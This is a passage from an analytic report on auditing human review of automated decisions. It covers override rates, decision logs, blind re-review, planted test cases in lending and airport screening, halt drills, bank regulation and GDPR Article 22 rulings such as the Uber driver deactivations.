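The screeners in Allegheny County had information that was missing from the score. They had the caller's account and could open the family's records, including those that the software had misread. Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the model's inputs, and Cigna's doctors signed denials without seeing the patient's file. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the records a key reason for the screeners' success. This is likely, because the screeners could check the records that the software had misread, but it is an inference, because no one compared screeners with and without access.

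Sele and Chugunova tested the freedom to disagree more directly. They gave it to randomly chosen participants, whose accuracy fell slightly. Kentucky's judges also had this freedom, with doubtful results, while Polish clerks had so little of it that they could hardly correct a profile they thought was wrong. Reviewers therefore seem to need discretion to correct errors, but it only helps if they have something to add.

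Reviewers can keep disagreeing with a system even when doing so is moderately difficult. Screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label, and they still rejected about a third of them. At naviHealth, former case managers said they could lose their jobs for departing from the algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't measure how many more labels screeners would have rejected without the approval requirement. The county could estimate this by comparing cases with placement scores of 17 and 18, which should be nearly alike apart from the label.

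The screen may also discourage disagreement. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether inmates will reoffend, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* notes that staff see the system's assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it, without stating their own judgement. The paper suggests the assessment acts as an anchor. When RisCanvi predicts that someone will reoffend, it is right only 18% of the time, so staff probably accept many predictions that turn out to be wrong. However, the 96.8% covers all assessments, and many of those that don't predict reoffending may be correct.

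The evidence on workload is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that screeners had time to inspect the records, but give no figures. The teams Grimon and Mills studied had only minutes to decide on each family, and typically one person looked up records while another took notes. This suggests that reviewers don't always need much time if they share the work.

Feedback is even harder to assess. An investigator's visit can show whether a screener was right to send someone, but if nobody visits the family, there is no such check on the screener's decision. Doctors who dismiss a warning may never learn that it was right, particularly if a colleague treats the patient later.

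Finally, many of Allegheny's screeners had probably learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, since the study's data end 17 months after its launch. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The county could find out by comparing how often screeners hired before and after the launch catch a wrong score.

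## What decision logs can and cannot show

De-Arteaga and colleagues could measure the Allegheny screeners' judgement because a software fault had shown the screeners some wrong scores. Few organisations will have such a fault to study, but most have a decision log, which records what the system proposed, what the reviewer decided and when. A detailed log also records which documents the reviewer opened and any reason she gave.

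### Two reviewers with the same override rate

A reviewer overrides a proposal either because it is wrong and she catches the error, or because it is right and she rejects it anyway. Her override rate is therefore

*R* = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *s* is her catch rate and *f* is her false override rate. Here *s* covers all wrong proposals, including those she never checks.

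Suppose the lender's software gets 2% of its proposals wrong, and two officers each review 1,000 of them.

| | Careful officer | Poor officer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False override rate | 1% | 2.63% |
| Wrong proposals rejected, of 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Correct proposals rejected, of 980 | 9.8 | 25.8 |
| Override rate | 2.78% | 2.78% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 2 | 18 |

The log contains only the override rate, *R*, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. But *R* does limit an officer's catch rate, which can't be higher than *R* ÷ *e*, where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong. If the lender knows from another source that 2% of proposals are wrong, and she overrides 0.5%, she catches at most a quarter of the errors. An override rate far below the error rate can therefore prove that review is weak, but a higher rate can't prove that review is good, because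 some of the overrides may be unjustified.

If an officer never overrides the software, the log shows it quickly. An officer who should override 2.78% of proposals has a 0.9722ⁿ chance of overriding none of *n* proposals, which falls below 5% at 107 cases. This assumes that each case has the same chance of an override, whatever happened in the others. But errors tend to cluster. One employer's new payslip format might cause ten errors in a day, then none might occur for weeks. Clustering makes long runs without an override more common than the formula implies.

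The software may also have improved. If it made no errors, the careful officer would have about a one in three chance of overriding nothing in 107 cases. A manager who applies this test to 20 careful officers should also expect one to fail it by chance.

The lender can learn more by re-examining the overrides, which takes little time because there are so few. About 65% of the careful officer's overrides are right, compared with 7% of the poor officer's. But this check cannot detect errors that an officer approves. If the software were wrong in 10% of cases and an officer caught only 18% of those errors, she could produce the same number of overrides as the careful officer, with the same share of them right. She would miss 82 errors in every 1,000 cases, compared with the careful officer's two.

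### How banks monitor overrides

Banks have monitored overrides of credit models for decades, mainly to make sure there aren't too many. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, told them to set a maximum override rate and track overrides by reason, separating those based on bank policy, on information the model lacked and on "gut feeling".

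The OCC also defined two override rates. A bank usually lends to applicants who score above a cut-off. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank turns down, and the low-side rate is the share of applicants below it whom the bank approves. The distinction is useful because the bank can check only the low-side overrides against repayments, and the OCC noted that this check can take up to two years.

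The OCC worried that too many overrides would defeat the purpose of having a model. It also worried about discrimination, since an officer who makes exceptions for some low-scoring applicants may not make them for equally qualified applicants of another race. BankersOnline, a trade website, repeated a rumour that examiners looked for discrimination once a lender overrode more than 10% of scores, but warned that this figure was not in the written procedures.

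The OCC (2011), in guidance developed with the Federal Reserve, told banks to treat overrides as a sign that a model was not working as intended or had limitations. If the override rate was high, or overrides consistently improved results, the model often needed revision. This is a sensible way to improve a model, because a reviewer who is regularly right probably knows something the developers could add. But the guidance gave banks no reason to investigate a reviewer who never disagreed with the model.

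European rules have a similar emphasis but also address the effect of overrides on capital. Some banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and a bank that overrides an estimate downwards can hold less capital. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), which have applied since January 2021, therefore limit overrides that lower the estimated risk but not those that raise it. Banks should set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model, but are not asked to set a minimum. They should also record the size, reason and date of each override, along with who made and approved it, and compare how well the model predicts before and after overrides.

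EU law also requires banks to analyse, for each officer, how the cases they overrode turned out. The rule is in Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which a bank quoted in a question to the EBA (2019). This analysis could distinguish careful officers from poor ones but, like re-examining overrides, it doesn't cover ratings that an analyst left unchanged. Banks do compare predicted and actual defaults across all borrowers, but that tests the model. A borrower with a 2% risk of default may default even if the rating was correct, and the default doesn't show whether anyone examined the rating before confirming it.

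The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to report overrides to their boards and forbids them from ignoring an approved model's outputs.

This emphasis is reasonable because the bank has tested its model, whereas nobody has tested an officer's hunch, and an officer may have a commercial reason to approve a doubtful borrower. The OCC also accepted that a bank could base its decisions on the score alone, in which case a low override rate is what the bank intended. But a lender that promises that an officer decides every application needs to know whether officers disagree with the model too rarely, which it can't learn from a maximum override rate.

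In April 2026, the US agencies withdrew most of their guidance to banks on model overrides. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the 2011 guidance and does not mention overrides. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance, which defined the two override rates, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

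The revised guidance still advises banks to monitor models and compare their outputs with actual outcomes, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. A US bank that uses a language model to draft loan decisions for an officer to approve therefore can't use this guidance to work out how often the officer should disagree. The agencies left banks to work out their own controls for such tools, and said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI.

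### Other signals in the log

The time an officer spends on a case can show that she didn't read the whole file. Suppose a loan file contains 1,200 words and nobody reads faster than 400 words a minute. An officer who decides within 20 seconds of opening the file has read at most a ninth of it. That may have been enough, since an experienced officer knows which page to look at and some applications are obviously hopeless. Long times are even harder to interpret, because an officer who has a file open for 20 minutes may be reading it carefully or may be away from her desk.

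The lender's officers averaged 72 seconds per application, but most applications got about 19 seconds. Because an average hides this difference, a manager should look at the full spread of review times, separately for simple and complicated files.

If the log shows which documents a loan officer opened, it can support a stronger conclusion. An officer who approves a loan without opening the payslip can't have noticed that it contradicts the software's summary, unless she read it in another program. Some systems also record a document as opened whenever it loads on the screen, even if she never reads it.

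Fifty approvals logged in the same second may mean that an officer approved the files without examining them, as probably happened at Cigna. The officer could also have examined them over a morning and confirmed them together. If the system records when each file was opened, those times would distinguish the two cases.

Written reasons are useful when they are specific. In *Model Management Best Practices*, the credit-scoring company FICO advises lenders to eliminate vague override codes such as "general" and "miscellaneous". The EBA prefers a predefined list of justifications where possible. A list makes reasons easy to count, but a busy officer may choose whichever entry comes first. To check for this, the lender could shuffle the order for a month and see whether the most frequently chosen reason changes. The same sentence can also legitimately appear in forty files, because many applicants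 have the same problem.

Comparing officers works best if the lender assigns cases at random. Otherwise the senior officer may override more because she gets harder files. By chance alone, two equally careful officers with 1,000 cases each will differ by seven or more overrides about a third of the time, so a gap of 31 against 24 means little. A gap of 28 against 5 needs an explanation, but it doesn't by itself show which officer is doing the job badly.

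Comparing an officer's own override rates under different conditions is often more informative. If she overrides 3.5% of proposals on quiet days and 1.5% when the queue is long, workload probably affects her decisions, unless the queue is long because a sales campaign has brought in many simple applications. Differences between morning and afternoon are also hard to interpret, since officers may leave awkward files until the afternoon. The lender could test whether the time of day matters by holding back a random tenth of the afternoon's applications until the next morning. These would then differ from the other afternoon applications only in when the officer saw them, though some applicants would wait longer for a decision.

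These signals are more convincing together. If an officer approved a file in 15 seconds, at the end of a long queue, with the payslips unopened, she almost certainly didn't check the applicant's income. But opening every document and waiting five minutes doesn't prove that an officer reviewed the file properly. She may have been thinking about something else, or may lack the skill to see what is wrong.

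### Autonomy granted one setting at a time

A decision log usually covers only the proposals that reach a reviewer. When a Claude Code user adds an allow-rule, the commands it permits no longer produce prompts, so her approval rate doesn't include them. An organisation also needs the history of the system's settings to find out how much the system decides alone.

Suppose the lender's credit committee lets the software grant loans of up to $1,000 without review. A manager may raise the limit without asking the committee, as long as each change affects no more than 10% of applications.

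| Limit | Applications decided without review | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5% | approved by the committee |
| $2,000 | 12% | 7 points |
| $3,000 | 20% | 8 points |
| $4,000 | 29% | 9 points |
| $5,000 | 38% | 9 points |

The manager had the authority to make each change, but the committee agreed to let the software decide 5% of cases and it now decides 38%. No change looks large when compared with the previous setting, as in the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. The lender would notice the increase if it compared each new setting with the last one the committee approved.

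Staffing records can reveal drift that doesn't involve settings. The rota and the number of applications give the maximum average time per case, so an auditor could have calculated the loan team's fall from 12 minutes to 72 seconds without the logs. Personnel files show how many officers made lending decisions before the software was introduced, and release notes show when the approve-all button was added. An auditor who puts these on one timeline with the override rate can see which changes came just before the rate fell, although the effects of two changes in the same month will be hard to separate.

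### Blind re-review

The lender can estimate *e* and *s* through blind re-review. It draws a random sample of decided cases, including approvals, removes the software's proposal and the first officer's decision, and has another officer decide each case from the original evidence. The sample has to be random because one chosen by the software's own risk score would leave out most of the errors the software made with high confidence.

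The second officer must not see the proposal. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. If the second officer knows that the software and a colleague both favoured the loan, her agreement adds little.

Her disagreement doesn't prove an error either. Suppose she re-reviews 500 cases, of which 10 are wrong. If she wrongly disagrees with 3% of the 490 correct ones, she adds about 15 false errors to the 10 real ones. A third person therefore has to settle each disagreement, ideally without knowing who gave which answer. Some cases will have no single right answer, and the lender should count these separately.

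The main practical problem is that errors are rare. With an error rate of 2%, a sample of 500 cases contains only about 10 errors. If the first officer caught seven, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. To narrow this to within 10 points either way, the lender would need about 80 errors, which means about 4,000 cases. At 12 minutes a case, even 500 cases take 100 hours, or more than twelve days of the loan team's entire time.

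The lender can get a better estimate by sampling overrides and approvals separately. Suppose each of the two officers has reviewed 10,000 proposals and overridden 278. For each officer, the lender re-reviews all 278 overrides and a random 500 of the 9,722 approvals. The careful officer has missed 20 errors, so about one should turn up in the sample of approvals. The poor officer has missed 180, so about nine should turn up. Scaling these counts up to all the approvals gives a likely range for the catch rate of about 6% to 20% for the poor officer and about 62% to 100% for the careful one. Re-reviewing 778 cases per officer is therefore enough to tell the two apart.

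Re-review also has the advantage of using the software's real errors, which may be harder to catch than typical ones. Ghanem applies an older statistical model by Eckhardt and Lee here. If the same cases are hard for both the system and the reviewer, more errors go uncaught than their average failure rates suggest. For example, suppose half of 1,000 loan files are simple and half are complicated. The software makes no errors on the simple files and errs on 4% of the complicated ones. An officer would miss 10% of errors in simple files and 50% in complicated ones. Their average failure rates, 2% for the software and 30% for the officer, suggest that the officer would miss six errors (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.3). But all the errors are in complicated files, so the officer misses ten (500 × 0.04 × 0.5).

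Those files are hard for the second officer too. Suppose 20 proposals are wrong, 10 in obvious ways and 10 in ways that hardly anyone would notice. The first officer catches nine of the obvious errors and none of the others, so her real catch rate is 45%. If the second officer recognises only the obvious errors, the lender will calculate a catch rate of 90% and an error rate for the proposals that is half its true size. More time and extra evidence, such as a telephone call to the employer, help the second officer. Waiting to see which loans fail also helps, although failure is weak evidence about any single loan. Planted cases avoid part of this problem because the organisation already knows the right answers.

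### Trend charts and their alarms

Measuring review once shows only how good it was that month, so an organisation has to repeat the measurement to detect drift. Many would use a control chart, which plots a weekly count against fixed limits. If the lender handles 2,000 applications a week and expects officers to override 2.78% of them, the expected count is about 56 overrides. Limits three standard deviations either side are roughly 34 and 77, and a count outside them triggers an investigation.

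The limits need to stay fixed. Suppose overrides fall by 2% a week, which would halve them in about eight months. The decline would probably trigger an alarm within 20 weeks if the lender kept the original limits. But if the lender recalculates the limits from the previous 12 weeks, there would probably be no alarm during the decline, because each week's expected count is only about 12% below the recent average, while the lower limit is about 40% below it.

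A weekly chart for an individual officer can cover too few cases to flag a drop in overrides. An officer who reviews 100 cases a week should override about three. The alarm threshold, three standard deviations below that, is less than zero, so the chart can't raise an alarm even if she overrides nothing. The lender would have to wait until each point covered more than about 315 cases.

More charts produce more false alarms. Tracking five signals weekly for 20 officers gives 5,200 readings a year. Limits at three standard deviations would produce about 14 false alarms, which a manager could investigate properly. If she reacted to every reading with less than a 5% chance of occurring, she would get about 260, and would probably start dismissing them the way doctors dismiss drug warnings.

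The override rate can also stay steady while officers miss many more errors. Suppose the software's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the officers' catch rate halves from 90% to 45%. They still catch 36 errors a week, so the override rate barely moves, but the errors they approve rise from four a week to 44. The lender would find this out only by re-reviewing approvals or from customer complaints. If its time is limited, it might therefore re-review 40 approvals every week, accepting that it needs several months of results before it can say much about the catch rate.

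### Quotas and the monitoring of staff

If officers override too rarely, a manager may be tempted to set a minimum rate, which officers can meet without reviewing proposals any better. For example, an officer required to override 2.5% of proposals could reject 25 in every 1,000 at random. If 2% of proposals are wrong, she would on average reject only 0.5 of the 20 wrong ones and turn down more than 24 applicants who should have had a loan. She could do less harm by changing loans by a dollar and recording the changes as overrides.

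People can also get around a maximum override rate. The OCC's 1997 guidance describes banks that sent applicants with scores between, for example, 190 and 210 to an analyst and then left them out of the override count. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told banks to measure overrides against the upper score. An officer can also change a model's inputs. If she re-enters an applicant's income until the score clears the cut-off, the log shows no override of the result. The EBA's guidelines cover overrides of both inputs and outputs, but the log shows changes to inputs only if the bank records them.

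Other targets are just as easy to meet. Officers can leave files open to satisfy a minimum reading time, click through documents without looking at them and paste in a reason. These signals are more useful for choosing which cases to re-review than for judging staff. Re-review is harder to game because an officer can do well only by getting cases right, but a manager can still weaken it by choosing lenient re-reviewers or replacing awkward cases in the sample. For model testing, the OCC's 2011 guidance recommends that testers generally have no stake in the outcome, and that a bank judge their independence by what they do and what changes as a result. The same principles apply to re-review, so somebody outside the lending team should draw the sample, and the lender should be able to point to decisions it changed because of the findings.

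Detailed logs can also harm the officers they record. A log precise enough to show that an officer approved a file in 15 seconds also shows when she took a break and how much she slowed down in the week her child was ill. If the employer uses the log for discipline, officers have a reason to look busy instead of asking for help with cases they don't understand. They may also take the blame for management's understaffing, which is the main reason an officer with 72 seconds per file doesn't read the files.

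The lender could reduce this drawback by keeping detailed records for only a few months and reporting results by team. But team results can hide a serious problem. If nine officers each catch 90% of errors and a tenth catches 10%, and all have similar caseloads, the team's catch rate is 82%, which looks acceptable even though one applicant in ten gets almost no protection. A reasonable compromise is to report by team routinely and look at an individual's records only when re-review finds more missed errors than chance would explain. The lender should tell officers this rule before it starts collecting the data.

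## Testing reviewers with planted cases and overrides with drills

Blind re-review finds few errors, so an organisation may need to plant wrong proposals in the queue. Airports already plant test cases in the X-ray images of passengers' bags, and researchers have studied how well this works. An organisation can also stop the system on purpose to find out whether an override works.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

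Airport screeners search X-ray images of baggage for guns, knives and bombs. These hardly ever appear, so a screener's ordinary work doesn't show how good she is at finding them. Threat image projection is software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the software then displays a message that the weapon was fictional. Many countries require airports to use this software.

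A screener's catch rate on planted cases is the share of projected weapons she finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier studies that found about 80% to 90%. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum rate must take extra training and pass a test before screening bags again.

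### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects on a noisy background. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that an image contained no tool. In a 2007 follow-up with X-ray images of baggage, people missed 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

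Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested US airport screeners on five sets of bags. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, weapons were common only in the fourth set. The screeners found a larger share of them there, and the improvement carried over to the last set. Practice may explain some of that carry-over, since the screeners had already seen four sets.

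How often each type of target appears also matters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

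If the same thing happens in lending, an officer who has seen hundreds of sound proposals may notice an odd payslip and let it pass. But checking a loan file differs from searching an image. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people started to include more doubtful items in it. A loan officer might likewise begin to reject proposals she would once have accepted. The lender can tell which is happening only if it measures both her catch rate and her false override rate.

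### Planting wrong loan proposals

The lender should start with errors its software has made, which it can collect from complaints, reversed decisions and blind re-review. Suppose the software once counted a joint account's whole income as the applicant's own. The lender can copy that file, change the names, dates and amounts, and keep the contradiction between the payslip and the bank statement. The planted cases should cover several types of error, including both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Some should contain correct proposals, because an officer who rejected every proposal would have a perfect catch rate.

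The planted files then have to enter the normal queue, at both busy and quiet times, and look like the others on the screen. Somebody outside the lending team should keep the list, so that neither the officers nor their manager can tell which files are planted.

Approving a planted case must not pay out any money. After the officer decides a case, the lending system can check it against the list of planted cases and discard any match before sending a payment or a letter. The lender should test this with a few cases before planting more. It should also remove planted cases from its business figures and from any data it uses to retrain the software.

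For each case, the lender records whether the officer rejected the proposal, her reason and how busy she was. If she rejects the joint-account file because the applicant's address looks odd, she hasn't caught the error.

She should then learn promptly that the case was planted and, if she approved it, see the evidence she missed. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect, probably because it keeps confirming that nothing was wrong. In the experiments that reduced the effect, people got feedback only during periods when targets were common. These findings support giving feedback on planted cases but not after every routine approval.

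Finally, the lender has to replace planted cases after using them, since officers talk to each other. It also needs to plant new types of error when it updates the software, because the new version may make different mistakes.

### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose an officer catches 90% of errors, and the lender plants 20 wrong proposals among her cases each month. It investigates if she catches 15 or fewer. If her catch rate is still 90% and the cases are independent, she will score that low by chance about 4% of the time. If her catch rate has fallen to 60%, she will score that low about 95% of the time.

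The test is much worse at detecting a smaller decline. The table compares it with a test of 100 planted errors, which the lender could run by combining five officers' results. The figures for the larger test assume that all five officers have the same catch rate.

| Actual catch rate | Chance of an alarm: 20 cases, 15 or fewer caught | Chance of an alarm: 100 cases, 84 or fewer caught |
|---|---|---|
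| 90% | 4% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% | 87% |
| 60% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

An officer whose catch rate falls from 90% to 80% misses twice as many errors, but a single monthly test of 20 cases will probably not reveal the drop. Over three months, the chance of at least one alarm rises to about 75%. However, an officer who stays at 90% has about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A single low score is therefore a good reason to retest an officer, but not to discipline her.

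### When reviewers recognise the test

Planted cases measure the wrong skill if reviewers can recognise them. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% contained an artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic scenario. In earlier interviews, screeners mentioned guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide one. Problems were more common when the software projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag or suitcase (8%).

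The airport's hit rate of 88% could therefore be too high, but by no more than about six percentage points. Even if screeners found all of the unrealistic 34%, they must have found about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall. Unrealistic images may do more harm by teaching screeners to look for signs of projection instead of weapons.

Planted loan files can be recognisable too, for example if the invented applicants always have round-number incomes. To check, the lender could show officers 20 planted files and 20 real files with errors, and ask which are which. If they get about half right, the planted files are probably realistic enough.

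### Errors that nobody thought to plant

A lender can plant only the kinds of error it knows about, and its officers may be worse at catching others. Ghanem proposes measuring this gap by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by her miss rate on independently planted errors. Suppose an officer misses 10% of planted errors, but blind re-review suggests she misses 40% of the software's real ones. The ratio is 4, so her score on planted cases makes her look much better than she is. This method can detect only large gaps, and neither planted cases nor blind re-review will reveal an error that nobody recognises.

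The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also sends role players through airport checkpoints with hidden weapons, which tests the whole checkpoint as well as the person at the X-ray screen. These tests can mislead too. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that in 2015 the TSA determined that earlier results from one of its two covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high. The TSA hired a contractor to run independent tests.

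GAO also found that airports had submitted incomplete results from threat image projection in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA had not analysed the results it did have at a national level, so for several years it had been planting cases without being able to say how well its screeners did across the country. It agreed to GAO's recommendation to collect complete data, which GAO later recorded as implemented.

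### How planting changes the work

If an officer reviews 400 proposals a month and eight of them (2%) are wrong, adding 20 planted errors raises the share to 28 in 420, or 6.7%. The lender is then measuring how she performs when errors are more than three times as common as usual.

This can be an advantage. In the earlier checking model, a check that costs an officer $10 is worth only $9 to her at a 2% error rate, but $30 at 6.7%, if missing a planted error costs her as much as missing a real one.

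Experiments suggest that planting cases can improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. Students missed fewer of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, or inserted a separate block of 50 displays, half of which contained one. Students got feedback only on the extra displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

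But the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. Similarly, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which the frequent appearance of a water bottle didn't help people find a rare gun. If a lender plants only forged payslips, its officers may therefore get better at spotting those, while their catch rate for other errors hardly changes.

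Planting can also make people too ready to report a problem. Chen and Howe had volunteers search images for simulated tumours, and planted enough extra ones to raise the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. Compared with having two people read each image, this increased both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with tumours from those without. The volunteers were not radiologists, and Chen and Howe did not compare planting with a single reader working without it, so the result doesn't show that planting is useless. But a higher catch rate alone isn't enough to show that planting helps. If planting raised an officer's catch rate from 70% to 90%, she would catch four more of the 20 errors in 1,000 proposals. If her false override rate also rose from 1% to 3%, she would wrongly reject about 20 more correct proposals.

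Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst of frequent targets also fades within a few dozen cases. A lender that plants cases only during an annual audit will learn how officers work during the audit, so it should plant a few all year.

### What to tell the staff

Officers may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, particularly if they learn about the planted cases only after missing one. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted images because they thought a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. The lender can likewise tell officers roughly how many cases it plants and what it does with the results, without revealing which cases they are.

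Telling officers that some cases are planted would slightly change what the test measures, since they may be more careful. But the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated, so a general warning evidently doesn't guarantee vigilance.

There is some evidence that staff can come to accept planted cases. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airport screeners said threat image projection made their work more engaging. The research also found that detection had improved at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not. Screeners might be less positive if a low score led straight to dismissal.

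The lender also has to allow time for the extra work. Twenty planted files a month, at 12 minutes each, take four hours. If the same-day target stays as it is, officers will have to take that time from real applicants.

### Stopping the system on purpose

An officer can catch every planted error and still be unable to stop a faulty system. To test whether staff can stop one, the lender needs override drills, in which they reject a proposal, halt the software and reverse decisions that have already taken effect. Ghanem lists a tested way to halt the system as one condition for effective oversight, and recommends logging each drill and how long the halt took. Ghanem's proposal includes no results from real drills, so there is less evidence for drills than for planted cases.

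The most useful measurement compares how long it takes to halt the software with how long a wrong decision takes to cause harm. Suppose the lender pays out each loan an hour after approval, and in a drill an officer reports that the software is misreading a new payslip format. She takes 25 minutes to find a manager who may stop the software and another 25 to reach an engineer who can. Payments already in the queue would continue for another 30 minutes, so the halt takes 80 minutes in total. At 30 loans an hour, the lender would have paid out 40 loans after her report, including every loan approved in the hour before it.

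The drill also shows that the lender could avoid most of the delay by letting any officer pause payments herself. It could also wait longer before paying out, which would give officers the time to intervene that Uber's safety driver didn't have when she looked up.

Airline pilots practise a similar decision in flight simulators, where they rehearse abandoning take-offs under time pressure. Before each take-off, the crew determine the highest speed at which they can begin to brake and still stop on the runway, so they know in advance when it will be too late. A lender could set a comparable deadline for each kind of decision.

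The lender should also practise reversing decisions. Staff could pick 20 refusals from the previous month, pretend that the software got them wrong, and see whether they can find every other applicant affected by the same fault. Paying money back or reopening an application may be easy, but an applicant may already have lost the house she wanted to buy. Ghanem would let software isolate a live server without a person's approval only if someone has tested that the server can be restored automatically. The lender could similarly require closer review before making decisions that its drills show it can't reverse.

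A scheduled drill doesn't show whether an officer would dare to stop the system without being told to. The lender can test that by planting ten files in a row with the same serious fault and seeing whether any officer asks for a halt. If one does, the lender should check afterwards whether she missed her same-day target and whether her manager held it against her.

### Working without the software

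When the software stops, somebody still has to decide the applications. Ghanem recommends scheduling practice without the system and regularly measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch unaided. The lender could switch off the software's recommendations for one morning every three months and give officers a set of past applications with known answers. It should record how many they get right and how long they take. A poor first result may only mean that officers have forgotten where to find a form, so the lender should repeat the test before concluding that they have lost the skill.

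At 12 minutes per application, the loan team can decide only 40 of the 400 that arrive each day, so halting the software for five days would leave 1,800 applications waiting. The lender needs to decide in advance which 40 to handle each day and whether to stop taking new applications or bring in extra staff. Without such a plan, managers will be reluctant to halt the software even when an officer has found a serious fault, because they know a backlog will build up but may be unsure whether the fault will cause harm.

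## How courts and regulators judge whether a human decided

A judge who hears from a refused applicant two years later has to work out from documents and testimony whether an officer really made the decision. Unlike the lender, which controls the queue, the judge can't plant cases or run drills. The answer can matter a lot, because European law treats a decision made by a person very differently from one made by software.

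### Why token review does not avoid Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the article applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person significantly. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody has invoked it.

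Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but having a clerk confirm each decision may not be enough to avoid it. EU guidelines, which Metikoš (2023) discusses, require more than a symbolic intervention, and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless suggests that most AI systems probably fall outside Article 22 because a person is involved somewhere.

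A lender that relies on an officer's click as proof of a human decision is therefore taking a risk. If a court finds that the click involved no real judgment, the lender has been making solely automated decisions all along, probably without the safeguards that Article 22 requires, because it thought the article didn't apply.

### The drivers Uber deactivated

Four drivers sued Uber after it permanently deactivated their accounts for fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software had only taken the initial step, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had made the final decision in each case. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's protocols required these employees to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

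In April 2023, the appeal court found that Uber had made three of the four decisions solely by automated means. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, this overturned the lower court's finding on human review, and the appeal court considered the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

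According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. But the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then made its decision based on the conversation.

An ordinary decision log could have supplied such figures. If the software had flagged 1,000 drivers in a year and the team had cleared 150 after speaking to them, the log would have shown that staff could change the outcome and sometimes did, but not that they cleared the right drivers. If the team had cleared nobody, Uber would have needed other evidence that staff had examined the cases, such as notes made at the time.

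The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before deactivating the account, which the court thought made human intervention plausible enough. This is a low standard, which a company could try to meet by adding a five-minute call to every deactivation. An interview shows that a person was involved, but an employee who reads questions from a script and confirms the software's finding whatever the driver says isn't really deciding.

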